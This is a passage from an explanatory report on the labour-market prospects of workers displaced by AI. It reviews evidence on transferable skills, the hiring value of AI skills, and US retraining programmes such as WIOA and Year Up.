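Overall demand for trainers is still growing quickly. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the company's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion in October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Advisor Perspectives that he wants to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". A hundredfold increase would mean 3 million contractors. A trainer who can move between projects may therefore keep finding work for years, but each new project needs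 knowledge that the models still lack.

Mercor's three founders became billionaires in 2025, when investors valued the company at $10 billion. They own shares in a company that profits from the whole market for training data, so the end of one project hardly affects them. But an hourly contractor loses her income when that project stops, and her pay includes no share of the revenue from the finished model.

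Most of what we know about trainers comes from journalists' interviews, which probably overrepresent people with striking stories. None of this reporting measures a typical trainer's yearly earnings or time without work, but it is enough to show that helping to build AI can provide a good income without job security.

### When a builder has bargaining power

Ownership is the most reliable source of bargaining power because it lasts after the work is finished. Few employees can get ownership, but some can ask for a bonus, a promotion or a share of the savings before they build a tool. The paralegal has a better chance of a raise if she asks while her automation is still a proposal the firm wants than if she asks a year after it starts running.

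The paralegal doesn't own the tool, so her bargaining power depends on knowing how to keep it working. Someone has to update it when the firm's terms change or the model behind it is replaced, and notice when it misses a clause. Knowing how to do this gives her an advantage as long as few others can. But to build the tool, she had to write down her colleagues' unwritten rules, which makes both her and them easier to replace. According to MIT News, the MIT economist Danielle Li says that workers are paid for the rarity of their skill and that AI "allows the skill to live outside of people". The paralegal could keep some of her power by keeping the instructions secret, but a sensible manager would see a tool that only one person understands as a risk and have someone else learn it.

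Skills that other employers want are safer for a worker, because she can take them with her. They also help her bargain with her current firm if it believes she might leave. In the patent study, employees who left the successful firms did not keep their pay gains, so much of what made them valuable was apparently tied to one employer. The paralegal would be in a stronger position if she could show another firm what she had built, but her automation contains her employer's confidential terms. AI trainers have the same problem, because strict non-disclosure agreements prevent them from describing much of their work.

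## What makes a move into a related job succeed

Workers who change occupation keep more of their pay when the new job involves similar tasks. German graduates who lost a job after ten years in an occupation took an estimated pay cut of about 12 percent if they moved to a similar occupation and 30 percent if they moved to a very different one. This favours building AI tools in or near one's own field over starting again as an engineer. But a similar job offers little safety if AI takes over the tasks that the two jobs share, or if nobody is hiring for it.

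### Skills that carry over

Some skills people learn at work, such as running a meeting, are useful almost anywhere, while others are useful in only one occupation. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) studied task-specific skills, which fall between these extremes because they are useful in any job with similar tasks. A carpenter can still use much of what he knows if he becomes a cabinet maker, but very little if he becomes a baker.

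Gathmann and Schönberg built task profiles of 64 occupations from a German survey of about 30,000 employees in each of four waves between 1979 and 1999. The survey asked employees which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, selling, teaching or planning, and each profile showed the share of an occupation's workers who did each task. The researchers then used social security records to follow the jobs and pay of West German men from 1975 to 2001.

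Men who changed occupation moved to more similar ones than they would have if they had picked jobs at random. As they gained experience, they moved to even more similar occupations, especially if they were graduates. A graduate's old pay predicted his new pay better when the two jobs were similar, with a correlation of 0.37 for the most similar tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the least similar tenth.

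These patterns could partly reflect selection, because the men who made distant moves may have been those nobody in their own field wanted. Gathmann and Schönberg therefore also looked at men who lost their jobs in plant closures, which affect good and bad workers alike. That does not completely remove the problem, because the men still had some choice over what they did next.

For these displaced men, each year in an occupation adds an estimated 1 percent or so to a graduate's pay, a gain he loses if he leaves the occupation, and another 2.3 percent that he keeps in proportion to how similar his next job is. After ten years, these gains amount to 10 and 23 percent. If he then moves to a similar occupation, meaning one closer than in about nine in ten actual moves, he loses the 10 percent and about a tenth of the 23, or 12.3 percent in total. If he moves to a distant one, farther than in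 about nine in ten actual moves, he loses the 10 percent and nearly nine tenths of the 23, or 30.1 percent.

On an $80,000 salary, he would earn about $70,200 after the similar move and $55,900 after the distant one. The distant occupation's pay scale would have to be about 25 percent higher than the similar one's for him to earn the same in both, before any training costs. The 9 percent premium for developer skills in American job advertisements is much too small to make up the difference, but the pay gap between two occupations can be large enough.

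Gathmann and Schönberg consider both losses minimum estimates, because the calculation leaves out how well the old job suited the worker. They estimate that task-specific skill accounted for at least 40 percent of the pay growth that graduates gained from experience in their first ten years. In the version published in 2010, they put its share of overall wage growth at up to 52 percent. The exact percentages may not apply to American office workers today, since the data cover only men and end in 2001.

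### How to measure the similarity of two jobs

Gathmann and Schönberg measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two occupations' profiles. The same method works with scores for skills. If one occupation has the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ and another has b₁, b₂ and b₃, their similarity is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)).

The result is 1 if both occupations use the skills in the same proportions and 0 if they have no skill in common. The scores below are invented.

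| Occupation | Analysis | Programming | Client work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Data analyst | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For the accountant and the engineer, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.80. The bottom is √1.04 × √1.31, or about 1.17, so the similarity is 0.69. The similarity is 0.91 between the accountant and the data analyst, and 0.90 between the data analyst and the engineer. An accountant who wants to become an engineer can therefore work as a data analyst first, which makes each move one between more similar jobs.

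Working as a data analyst does not make her accounting experience count for more in engineering, though. Gathmann and Schönberg weight the years in each earlier job by its similarity to the present one. By this method, ten years of accounting are worth about 6.9 years of engineering experience whichever route she takes. Two years as a data analyst would raise her total to 8.7 years, compared with 8.9 if an employer had hired her as an engineer straight away.

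The main benefit of the intermediate job is that she is more likely to get it than an engineering job. She also earns a salary while she learns to program, and if she never becomes an engineer, she still has an occupation that uses most of her skills.

### What a similarity score leaves out

The formula compares the mix of skills and ignores their level. A junior post with exactly half the data analyst's scores (0.45, 0.25 and 0.15) would have a similarity of 1 with that job. In the example, the accountant has to raise her programming score from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. That could take years, even though each step has a similarity of about 0.9.

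The score is also the same in both directions, even when one move is harder than the other. A paralegal's tasks overlap heavily with a lawyer's, but a paralegal needs a licence to practise law, while a lawyer needs no new licence to do a paralegal's work.

A high score also doesn't mean that jobs are available. The accountant may find no openings for data analysts where she lives, and junior openings for engineers have become scarcer. Some employers also prefer applicants who have already held the same job title over those who have done even very similar work under a different one.

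Moving into a related job may not protect workers from AI, because the occupations most similar to their own are often exposed too. An accountant who becomes a data analyst, for example, may keep most of her pay but still face the same threat. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) maps American-style networks of occupations that share work activities. Workers in a well-connected occupation can move to many other jobs because their skills are versatile. But if AI eliminates many jobs across a cluster of connected occupations, workers there also lose the jobs they would usually move to.

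### Who is well placed to change jobs

A displaced worker also needs time to look for a job and jobs nearby to apply for. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of workers' capacity to adapt from their savings, their age, the density of jobs where they live and how well their skills transfer. The index covers 300 occupations that make up about 92 percent of the American workforce.

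In their working paper on the method, Manning and Aguirre exclude homes, vehicles and businesses from savings and subtract unsecured debts. They measure age by the share of an occupation's workers who are 55 or older, and a larger share lowers the occupation's score. The four parts count equally. The final score is a percentile, so a score of 75 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75 percent of American workers.

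The measure of transferable skills is an occupation's average similarity to every other one, with more weight given to large and growing occupations. Similarity is again the cosine. Suppose a secretary could move to only two occupations. One has 100,000 jobs, is expected to grow by 20 percent and has a similarity of 0.9 to her own. The other has 300,000 jobs, no expected growth and a similarity of 0.5. The weights are 120,000 and 300,000, so the average is 0.61.

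Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of the workforce studied, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to find new work. They mostly have clerical, administrative support and assistance jobs. The working paper's occupation scores, which predate these totals, show how wide the gap is:

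| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

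The working paper counted 6.1 million poorly placed workers in an analysis of 356 occupations. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* reports that 86 percent of these workers were women. The total was almost halved in the later version, so the size of the group depends on details of the data and method. In both versions, the group is mainly in clerical and administrative work.

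Exposed workers score well mainly because of their savings and where they live. In the working paper, exposure correlated at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Learning to build AI tools would directly improve only a secretary's skills, so if she has no savings, she may still have to take the first job she finds.

The index predicts how well workers would cope with losing their jobs. Manning and Aguirre did not follow displaced workers to check whether those in high-scoring occupations found better jobs. They chose the index's four parts from earlier research on job loss, which supports some of them only weakly. In one study they cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their pay in the next job. In another, workers whose share of transferable skills was 10 points higher had earnings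 losses that were 1 to 4 percent smaller.

Research by Neffke and others found that displaced workers who took jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who took less demanding jobs never did. Some of this difference is probably selection, because more capable people are more likely to get demanding jobs. Still, the finding is a reason for a displaced accountant not to take a bookkeeping job simply because it is the closest match.

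The scores are also averages, so a secretary with large savings is better placed than her occupation's score suggests. Past research mostly covers workers who lost their jobs while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. If AI displaced many clerical workers at once, they would compete for the same openings. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which has low AI exposure but would be a less promising option if many clerical workers moved into it.

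### How recruiters respond to AI skills

A worker who has the skills for a related job still needs an employer to notice those skills. In the experiment reported in Stephany, Teutloff and Leone's *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, 1,725 people with hiring experience compared pairs of invented CVs for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer, and picked one candidate from each pair to interview. Two equal candidates would each have a 50 percent chance of being picked, and listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance by 8 to 15 percentage points.

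Certificates usually added little. Among candidates with no disadvantage in age or education, those with a company certificate had a 62 percent chance of an interview, and those who claimed AI skills without one did almost as well. AI skills helped software engineers most and graphic designers least. About 44 percent of the recruiters who assessed designers expressed negative views of AI skills, roughly twice the share among those who assessed engineers.

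AI skills also helped older candidates. Against a rival of about 32, a candidate of about 60 without AI skills had a 30 to 38 percent chance of an interview, depending on the job. AI skills raised that chance to close to 50 percent for older office assistants and software engineers.

Stephany and colleagues found the strongest case for a certificate among office assistants without a bachelor's degree. A university certificate raised their chances by up to 25 percentage points, but claiming the skill without a certificate helped nearly as much. On the study's log-odds scale, the effect was 1.02 for the university certificate and 0.93 for the claim, a difference well within the margin of error. Certificates from companies and LinkedIn had smaller estimated effects than the claim. These results are weak support for spending much money on a certificate.

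Recruiters who used AI at least weekly strongly favoured candidates with AI skills, while those who used it monthly or less often showed little preference. AI skills may therefore do little to help an applicant at a firm whose managers rarely use AI.

The experiment cannot show whether building AI tools helps more than using them, because the CVs combined both kinds of skill. The office assistants' skills included writing prompts, which is a user's skill, and automating workflows with Zapier and Microsoft Power Automate, which is close to the paralegal's work building automations. The engineers' skills included both debugging code with AI and developing applications on language models.

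The candidates were not changing occupation either; the fictitious office assistants, for example, had already worked in similar roles. The results therefore suggest that AI skills help an experienced office assistant get another office job, but they are much weaker evidence that those skills would get her hired as an engineer. The advantage is also over applicants without AI skills, so it would shrink as more applicants listed them.

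The experiment did not measure actual hiring, and the evidence from real vacancies is less encouraging. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 applications to British employers and found little sign of a dependable reward for these skills. Their data date from 2021, before ChatGPT made AI relevant to most office jobs, so employers may respond more favourably now.

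### Whether to build on a field or start again

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that displaced workers should build on what they already know. In their view, knowledge of a field is scarce, while people can learn to use AI tools. A former paralegal who understands contract law can catch a clause that an AI agent has invented, and a former financial analyst can find the circular assumption in a valuation. Gupta and Kumar identify seventeen kinds of emerging job, from AI workflow designer to AI compliance officer, that they say require this sort of judgement but no programming. They think programmes that send displaced workers to coding bootcamps are solving the wrong problem.

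The German findings support part of this argument. A paralegal who moves into designing and checking legal automations keeps using most of what she has learned, and she can also become an AI builder through that work.

Gupta and Kumar, however, base their advice on a model and on job advertisements, and did not test it on retrained workers. In early 2026, Indeed listed only about 1,500 American vacancies for AI reviewers and 1,460 for AI workflow designers. In the paper's mildest scenario, AI agents would eliminate about 58,000 administrative, financial and legal positions in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. Vacancies at one moment understate how many people such jobs could eventually employ, but those listed equal only a small fraction of the positions lost in that scenario.

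Field knowledge also might not stay scarce if AI agents work as Gupta and Kumar describe. They imagine one person checking the work of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, a firm with fifty bookkeepers needs only one of them as a reviewer, and the other forty-nine know the field just as well. Field knowledge would then be plentiful unless customers wanted far more bookkeeping at the lower price, or checking took many more people than Gupta and Kumar suppose.

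The best argument for full technical retraining is that skill at a task is worth little if AI does the task. The German estimates assume that the tasks a worker knows will keep their value. If verbal skills lose more of their value than mathematical ones, as some modelling predicts, a paralegal who stays close to legal work could keep nearly all her skill and still see her pay fall.

Technical jobs also sometimes pay enough to make up for moving into a less related job. Deming and Noray found that technical workers with degrees in other subjects had an early pay advantage of nearly 40 percent, which halved within a decade. That early advantage is more than the 25 percent or so needed to match a move into a similar job, but most of these workers probably had little experience to lose.

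Age and experience therefore matter a great deal. A 25-year-old who is good at mathematics gives up little by retraining as an engineer and has decades to recover the cost, provided she can get a first job. A 45-year-old accountant gives up much more and has less time, so she is usually better off learning enough programming to automate accounting work or become a data analyst, and going further only if an employer offers her a route into engineering. Leaving the field makes more sense if AI is already doing most of its work and the neighbouring jobs are shrinking too.

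Data on people who have retrained can show how such moves turn out in practice. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.6 million spells of publicly funded training in the United States.

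## What evaluations of retraining found

Publicly funded training in the United States seems to raise the pay of people who come from jobs exposed to AI. The gain is larger when they train for work that is less exposed. The largest randomised trial of ordinary public training found no benefit. However, a year-long programme that selects its students carefully and places them with employers was still raising their pay by 30 percent in the seventh year. No completed trial seems to have tested teaching people to build AI tools.

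### Pay after training for workers from exposed jobs

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is the main American law that funds job training. It replaced a similar law, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), in 2014. The courses it funds range from nursing degrees to data analysis with Microsoft Office and Python, and trainees pay no fees. Many more people use WIOA services only for help finding a job.

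Hyman and colleagues used the people who got only job-search help to estimate how the trainees would have done without training. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, they paired each trainee with one of these people who had left the system in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among those who met these conditions, they chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location and receipt of benefits.

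They then compared the pairs' earnings over the three quarters after they left. Below, "more exposed" occupations are those with above-median exposure, and all amounts are in 2010 dollars.

| Trainees | Quarterly earnings before training | Quarterly gain over their matches |
|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 |
| Training for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 |
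| Training for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 |

People from exposed occupations gained about 13 percent of their earlier pay. The August version also reports that trainees who aimed for "AI-intensive" work gained 29 percent less, but this compares their gain of $1,039 with the $1,466 gained by people from exposed occupations. The two groups overlap, because a former office clerk who trains for another exposed job belongs to both. Trainees who aimed for other work gained $2,272, and measured against them the gap is 54 percent. Neither gap shows how much the same person would have gained from a different course. Those who aimed for exposed jobs had earned about $2,200 a quarter more beforehand, so they had more pay to recover.

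Here, "AI-intensive" means only that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, not that the work involves building AI. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, the most common jobs before training were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. A cashier who trains as an office clerk therefore counts as aiming for AI-intensive work. The 29 percent penalty is no evidence against learning to build AI tools, but it is a reason to avoid training for a job that AI can largely do. The exposed half of occupations also includes machinists and product inspectors, so the results are not only about office workers.

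In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Another revision, which covers 1.9 million spells of training, gives figures of $900 and $2,900. Trainees from less exposed occupations did well throughout. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to the growth of courses in skills that complement AI. Those courses come closest to the advice to build AI tools, but a skill can complement AI without involving building anything.

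The August version suggests labour shortages as another reason for the rise. Gains were largest in the years when employers were most short of workers, and a training certificate may count for more when firms have to consider people they would usually pass over. If so, the gains could shrink in a slump, when more displaced workers would need them. But Hyman and colleagues also cite an earlier review by David Card and others of more than 200 evaluations, in which programmes appeared to work better in weak labour markets.

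The August sample includes only people who had earnings in all six quarters observed. Excluding the others would be a serious flaw if training often left people without work, but adding people with no earnings barely changed the results. Missing occupation codes are a bigger concern. Only 22 percent of training spells had codes, and the final sample was 108,215 spells out of more than 1.6 million. Trainees with and without codes were similar in most recorded respects, but they may have differed in ways that were not recorded.

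The trainees had also earned less than many knowledge workers, about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, or roughly $60,000 today. Only about a third of those from exposed jobs had a college degree. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns in Harvard's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) against concluding that everyone should enter a training programme.

The comparison also starts when people leave the system, so it omits any pay they lost while they were in it. Trainees from exposed jobs stayed for about five quarters, almost two more than their matches. Although the courses are free, a trainee would lose about $20,800 if she gave up her usual pay for those extra quarters. At $1,466 a quarter, she would need three and a half years to make it up. The loss is often smaller, because some trainees work while they study and others would have been unemployed anyway.

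### What "AI-retrainable" means

Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI-retrainable". An occupation qualifies if the trainees who left it did at least as well, on average, as the workers they were matched with, both in raising their pay and in moving to more AI-exposed work.

This share is less impressive than it sounds. If training had no effect, a trainee would still earn more than her match about half the time and move to more exposed work than her match about half the time. If the two outcomes were unrelated, both would happen about a quarter of the time. Among individual trainees, 26 to 34 percent met both conditions, counting ties.

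The researchers also built an AI Retrainability Index to rank the occupations that people leave. For each job that trainees move to, the index multiplies the rise in AI exposure compared with their matches by the change in pay, rescaled so that the worst change is 0 and the best is 1. It then combines the results for all the destinations. Because of the rescaling, a pay cut can still contribute to a high score.

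For example, suppose changes in pay range from a loss of 20 percent to a gain of 30 percent. A loss of 5 percent becomes 0.3 on the converted scale, and if exposure rises by 0.5 more than for the matches, the move scores 0.15. A gain of 20 percent becomes 0.8, but if exposure rises by only 0.1 more, the move scores 0.08. The index therefore ranks a pay cut in a much more exposed job above a raise in a slightly more exposed one.

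A high rank is not necessarily good news for someone who wants higher pay or a safer job. Legal occupations rank first of 23 groups. Paralegals are the largest occupation in that group, and one of the jobs they took after retraining was insurance claims clerk, which Hyman and colleagues call "presumably machine-substitutable". The group that includes nursing assistants ranks 20th, even though nursing assistants raised their pay by becoming registered nurses. The group that includes customer service representatives ranks 22nd because those workers moved to jobs that AI can do less of, such as truck driving.

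### Why another study of the same programme is less hopeful

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) programme. The study, partly from Google DeepMind, found that the programme rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate. Among those with usable records, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

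Fewer than 5 percent of these people received training. The rest got services such as career advice and job matching. The main finding is therefore about a system that mostly helps people find work. Hyman and colleagues asked what training adds to that help.

Trainees did somewhat better in Jacobs and Canedy's data. About 76 percent of trainees with complete records earned more afterwards. However, trainees had started with about half the pay of other participants, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the gain was recovery from a temporary drop in pay.

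People often sign up for training just after their earnings have fallen, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. If a woman who normally earns $10,000 a quarter drops to $7,000 before she enrols and later returns to $10,000, her pay has risen by $3,000 even if the course taught her nothing. Comparing her with a similar person who did not train and whose pay fell by the same amount corrects for this, as long as both would have recovered equally well without training.

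In Hyman and colleagues' August sample, the dip in pay before training was small and similar for trainees and their matches. Trainees from exposed jobs earned $11,140 two quarters before they entered and $10,690 in the last quarter before. Their matches' pay fell from $11,310 to $10,810. Recovery from the dip therefore cannot explain much of the $1,466 gain. Jacobs and Canedy's 76 percent figure compares trainees with their own earlier pay, so it does not rule out recovery from a dip.

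The two studies also count different things as success. Jacobs and Canedy score each person with the formula

I = 0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M,

where W is the change in pay, and C and M are the changes in how much routine mental and routine manual work the job involves. Each is on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula rewards higher pay and less routine work.

A former customer service representative who becomes a truck driver might have a W of 0.10, a C of −0.05 and an M of 0.30. Her score is 0.05 + 0.0125 − 0.075, or about −0.01. She counts as slightly worse off, despite her higher pay, because her new job has more routine manual work. Hyman and colleagues' main comparison measures only pay, so the same move counts in favour of training if she earns more than the worker she is matched with.

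Such moves are common. Truck driving was the most common occupation after WIOA training in Jacobs and Canedy's data, accounting for 16 percent of trainees. They measured routine work because the automation of 2017 to 2023 came mostly from ordinary computerisation, and they acknowledge that a less routine job can be more exposed to AI. Routine work may be the better measure for those years, but exposure to AI is closer to what office workers now worry about.

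On average, the training did little to move people out of routine jobs. Trainees' average change in routine work was 0.02 for mental tasks and 0.06 for manual tasks. By the formula, these positive numbers mean slightly more routine work, although the paper describes them as improvements.

Jacobs and Canedy also ran a matched comparison. Trainees scored 0.009 lower than similar participants who had not trained, which is close to no effect. This result disagrees most directly with Hyman and colleagues, but the score mixes pay with routine work, so it does not show whether training raised pay. The matching was also difficult because few people without training resembled the trainees, and the researchers had to reuse many of them.

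The trends over time seem to conflict as well. The share of all participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in the 2020 programme year to 48 percent in 2023, when Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains from training. Both findings can be true, because the gain from training is the difference between people who trained and similar people who did not, and that difference can grow if the second group does worse.

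Missing data affect this study even more, because only 1.2 percent of the records had occupation codes from both before and after the programme. Jacobs and Canedy think the places that keep good records may also run better programmes. They also could not score people without recorded earnings after the programme, so their results are probably too favourable.

Hyman and colleagues' study is better evidence on pay, because it compares trainees with similar people and reports the difference in dollars. But the matching cannot account for motivation or a caseworker's judgement. Caseworkers decide who enters training and may choose the people they expect to do well. About 30 percent of trainees from exposed jobs had work when they entered the system, compared with 20 percent of the people they were matched with. Assigning training places by lottery would remove this possible bias.

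### What the national experiment found

In a study for the US Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups between November 2011 and April 2013. The researchers had also picked the job seekers' 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to most of the country.

According to Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, people in the first group could get everything the programmes offered, including money for training. The second group could get individual help from staff, but no training money from the programmes for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to everyone at a job centre. Comparing the second group with the third shows the effect of offering staff help, and comparing the first with the second shows the effect of offering training as well.

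Help from staff raised earnings over 30 months by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the source of the earnings data. There was no sign that offering training as well raised earnings further.

This was a weak test of training itself, because only a minority of the first group received training money and many people in the second group found other ways to pay for a course. By the start of the second year, the two groups were enrolling in training at the same rate. If the offer raises the share of people who train from 30 to 40 percent, and training adds $3,000 to each trainee's earnings, average earnings in the first group rise by only $300, which is easy to miss.

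The study followed people long enough to detect an early benefit. A typical trainee started a course near the end of the third month and finished about five months later, which left nearly two years of survey data. Mathematica also thinks the effect was unlikely to grow later, because the difference in enrolment disappeared so early.

Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), who reported the experiment, caution that its results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more money for the programmes. The point about the economy fits Hyman and colleagues' finding that gains from training were largest in the tight labour market of recent years and smaller at the start of the period they cover, when the experiment took place.

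Some of the gain attributed to training may also come from staff help. A caseworker has to assess anyone who wants a WIOA course, so trainees may get more individual attention than people who ask only for job-search help. Spread evenly over 30 months, the experiment's gain from staff help comes to between $330 and $710 a quarter. If the trainees got that much extra help and their matches got none, the help would account for between a fifth and a half of the $1,466 gain.

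Their matches also received help, though, and help with finding a job can raise pay on its own. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, report a randomised trial with 23,549 people who claimed unemployment benefits in 2022 and 2023. Selection for the state's re-employment programme raised their annualised wages by $1,153. This is a reason for displaced workers to ask for individual help whether or not they take a course. Individual help takes much less time than a course, and the randomised evidence for it is stronger.

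### Programmes that train for one industry with employers

Sectoral training programmes prepare people for jobs in one industry and involve its employers from the start. Examples include Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST.

Year Up is the most relevant test for office work. It teaches low-income people aged 18 to 24 technical and professional skills for jobs in information technology or finance. After six months of classes, they spend six months as full-time interns at local employers, often large companies. They also get a mentor, college credit, help finding a job and a weekly stipend, typically $150 during the classes and $220 during the internship.

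Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that reviews evidence on social programmes, summarises a randomised trial of Year Up with 2,544 young adults at eight sites. In the seventh year after the lottery, those who won a place earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than those who did not. The effect showed no sign of fading and was large at almost every site. The figures imply that the comparison group earned about $27,500 a year, so the programme raised low pay somewhat but did not bring it up to an engineer's salary.

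Year Up selects applicants who seem motivated and whose personal difficulties are manageable, so the result applies only to people like them. A programme that admitted everyone could have a smaller effect, even with the same lessons and internships.

Year Up's support is expensive, at about $28,290 per participant. Employers pay $16,700 of this for their interns. Paying gives them a reason to assign the interns useful work, and they can see how well the interns do before deciding whether to hire them. Interns also finish with six months of experience, which people who change occupation tend to lack.

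Jacobs and Canedy cite estimates that some 200,000 people a year receive vouchers for ordinary WIOA training, at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. Recipients choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable information on results. In 2023–24, less than 10 percent of the training was paid on-the-job training, and 2 percent was apprenticeships.

Apprenticeships were also the only kind of training that did clearly better in Jacobs and Canedy's matched comparison. Apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar non-apprentices. The gain came from pay, since their work became no less routine on average. This is weaker evidence than the Year Up trial because apprentices were younger than other participants (28 on average, compared with 37) and more likely to have a job already, and the matching did not remove all such differences. Still, both results favour training that includes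 a real job.

Per Scholas is the closest of the three to software work. It offers free courses in IT support, software engineering, Java programming and cybersecurity, and has taught more than 30,000 people. In *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the American Institutes for Research credits it with lasting gains in earnings.

None of this shows that a similar programme would work for a displaced 45-year-old accountant. Year Up's students were not working or studying full-time, so they gave up little to train for a year. An accountant might also have to compete with 22-year-olds for an internship. WIOA's results also worsen with age. Among participants aged 20 to 24, 65 percent had a positive score, compared with 50 percent of those aged 55 to 59, although most of these people received only job-search help.

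### Coding courses and training in AI

WIOA records are a poor source on coding courses, because trainees most often go into truck driving and health care. Christopher Bollinger and Kenneth Troske conducted one of the few academic evaluations, of a Kentucky coding programme called Code Louisville. Hyman and colleagues cite its finding that women did better than men. If that holds elsewhere, it would matter for clerical workers, most of whom are women.

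Training providers usually report how many of their students found jobs, but readers can't tell from this how many would have found one anyway. For example, Correlation One's *Tech for Jobs* covers a data analytics course in Jordan. By June 2026, 1,751 of the 4,360 people who enrolled (40 percent) had found a new job or a better one. If 35 percent would have done so without the course, it helped only about one person in twenty.

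Correlation One's programme is also a randomised trial, and it should show how much technical training adds to coaching and help finding a job. Neither the Year Up trial nor most others can show this. The organisers randomly divided 6,199 applicants into three groups. One gets technical training, coaching and help finding a job, another gets only the coaching and job help, and the third gets nothing. The researchers plan to ask about work and earnings after 12 and 24 months, and have not yet published the effects.

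This trial comes closest to testing the advice to build AI tools. Data analysis is a plausible halfway step from accounting to engineering, and the course lasts 16 weeks, so an office worker could take it. But most participants were young graduates in a country with few jobs for them. Among those who started without work, 50 percent of people under 30 found a job, compared with 32 percent of those aged 30 to 49. These figures suggest that older applicants had a harder time getting hired, but they do not show which group the course helped more.

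Two trials of AI training are under way. *AI Integration in Hiring* began in July 2026 and runs until the end of 2027. It randomly varies whether job applicants receive training in AI skills and whether AI helps to assess their CVs, then compares who is hired and how well they perform. *Using Generative AI Well* (2026) offers school leavers in Switzerland a short course on using AI well in their applications, so it is training for AI users. It will follow their move into apprenticeships until 2028. AIR's new study with Per Scholas tests AI as an aid to finding a job rather than AI training.

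RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded in 2026, has more than $500 million to try out new kinds of training and incentives. That is enough to pay for a proper test of whether learning to build AI tools pays better than learning to use them. According to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), it is starting with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

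Such a test would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 × (*s*/*d*)², where *s* is the standard deviation of earnings (how much they vary) and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. Job advertisements suggest that builders earn at most about $4,000 a year more than users in comparable jobs. If the standard deviation is $40,000, the trial needs 1,600 people in each group, or 3,200 in total, which is more than the Year Up trial had. If only half of those who take the building course then take jobs that use it, the average difference falls to $2,000 and the trial needs 12,800 people in total.

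## Where displaced knowledge workers went

About two thirds of Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, only about half earned as much as before. Some people moved into AI jobs, mostly from research, data analysis and engineering, but no source counts how many of them had lost a job first.

### What each kind of data can show

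Online professional profiles are the quickest way to follow people from one job title to the next. They cover millions of workers but rarely show why a job ended, so a programmer who left for a better offer looks the same as one whose employer cut her post. Profiles also show no next job for people who find no work.

Suppose 100 software engineers lose their jobs and 65 find new ones, half of them in software engineering. The new jobs listed on their profiles would suggest that half stayed in the occupation, although only about a third of the original 100 did.

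Surveys of displaced workers avoid both problems. Every two years since 1984, the US government has asked a large sample of households about jobs lost in the previous three calendar years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) covers people aged 20 or over, and most of its figures are for those who had held the job they lost for at least three years.

The survey's interviewers do not ask whether AI was the reason someone lost a job. The survey also leaves out self-employed people who lose their work, such as freelance translators. The results for January 2026 did not come out until late August.

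### What software engineers, translators and SEO specialists did next

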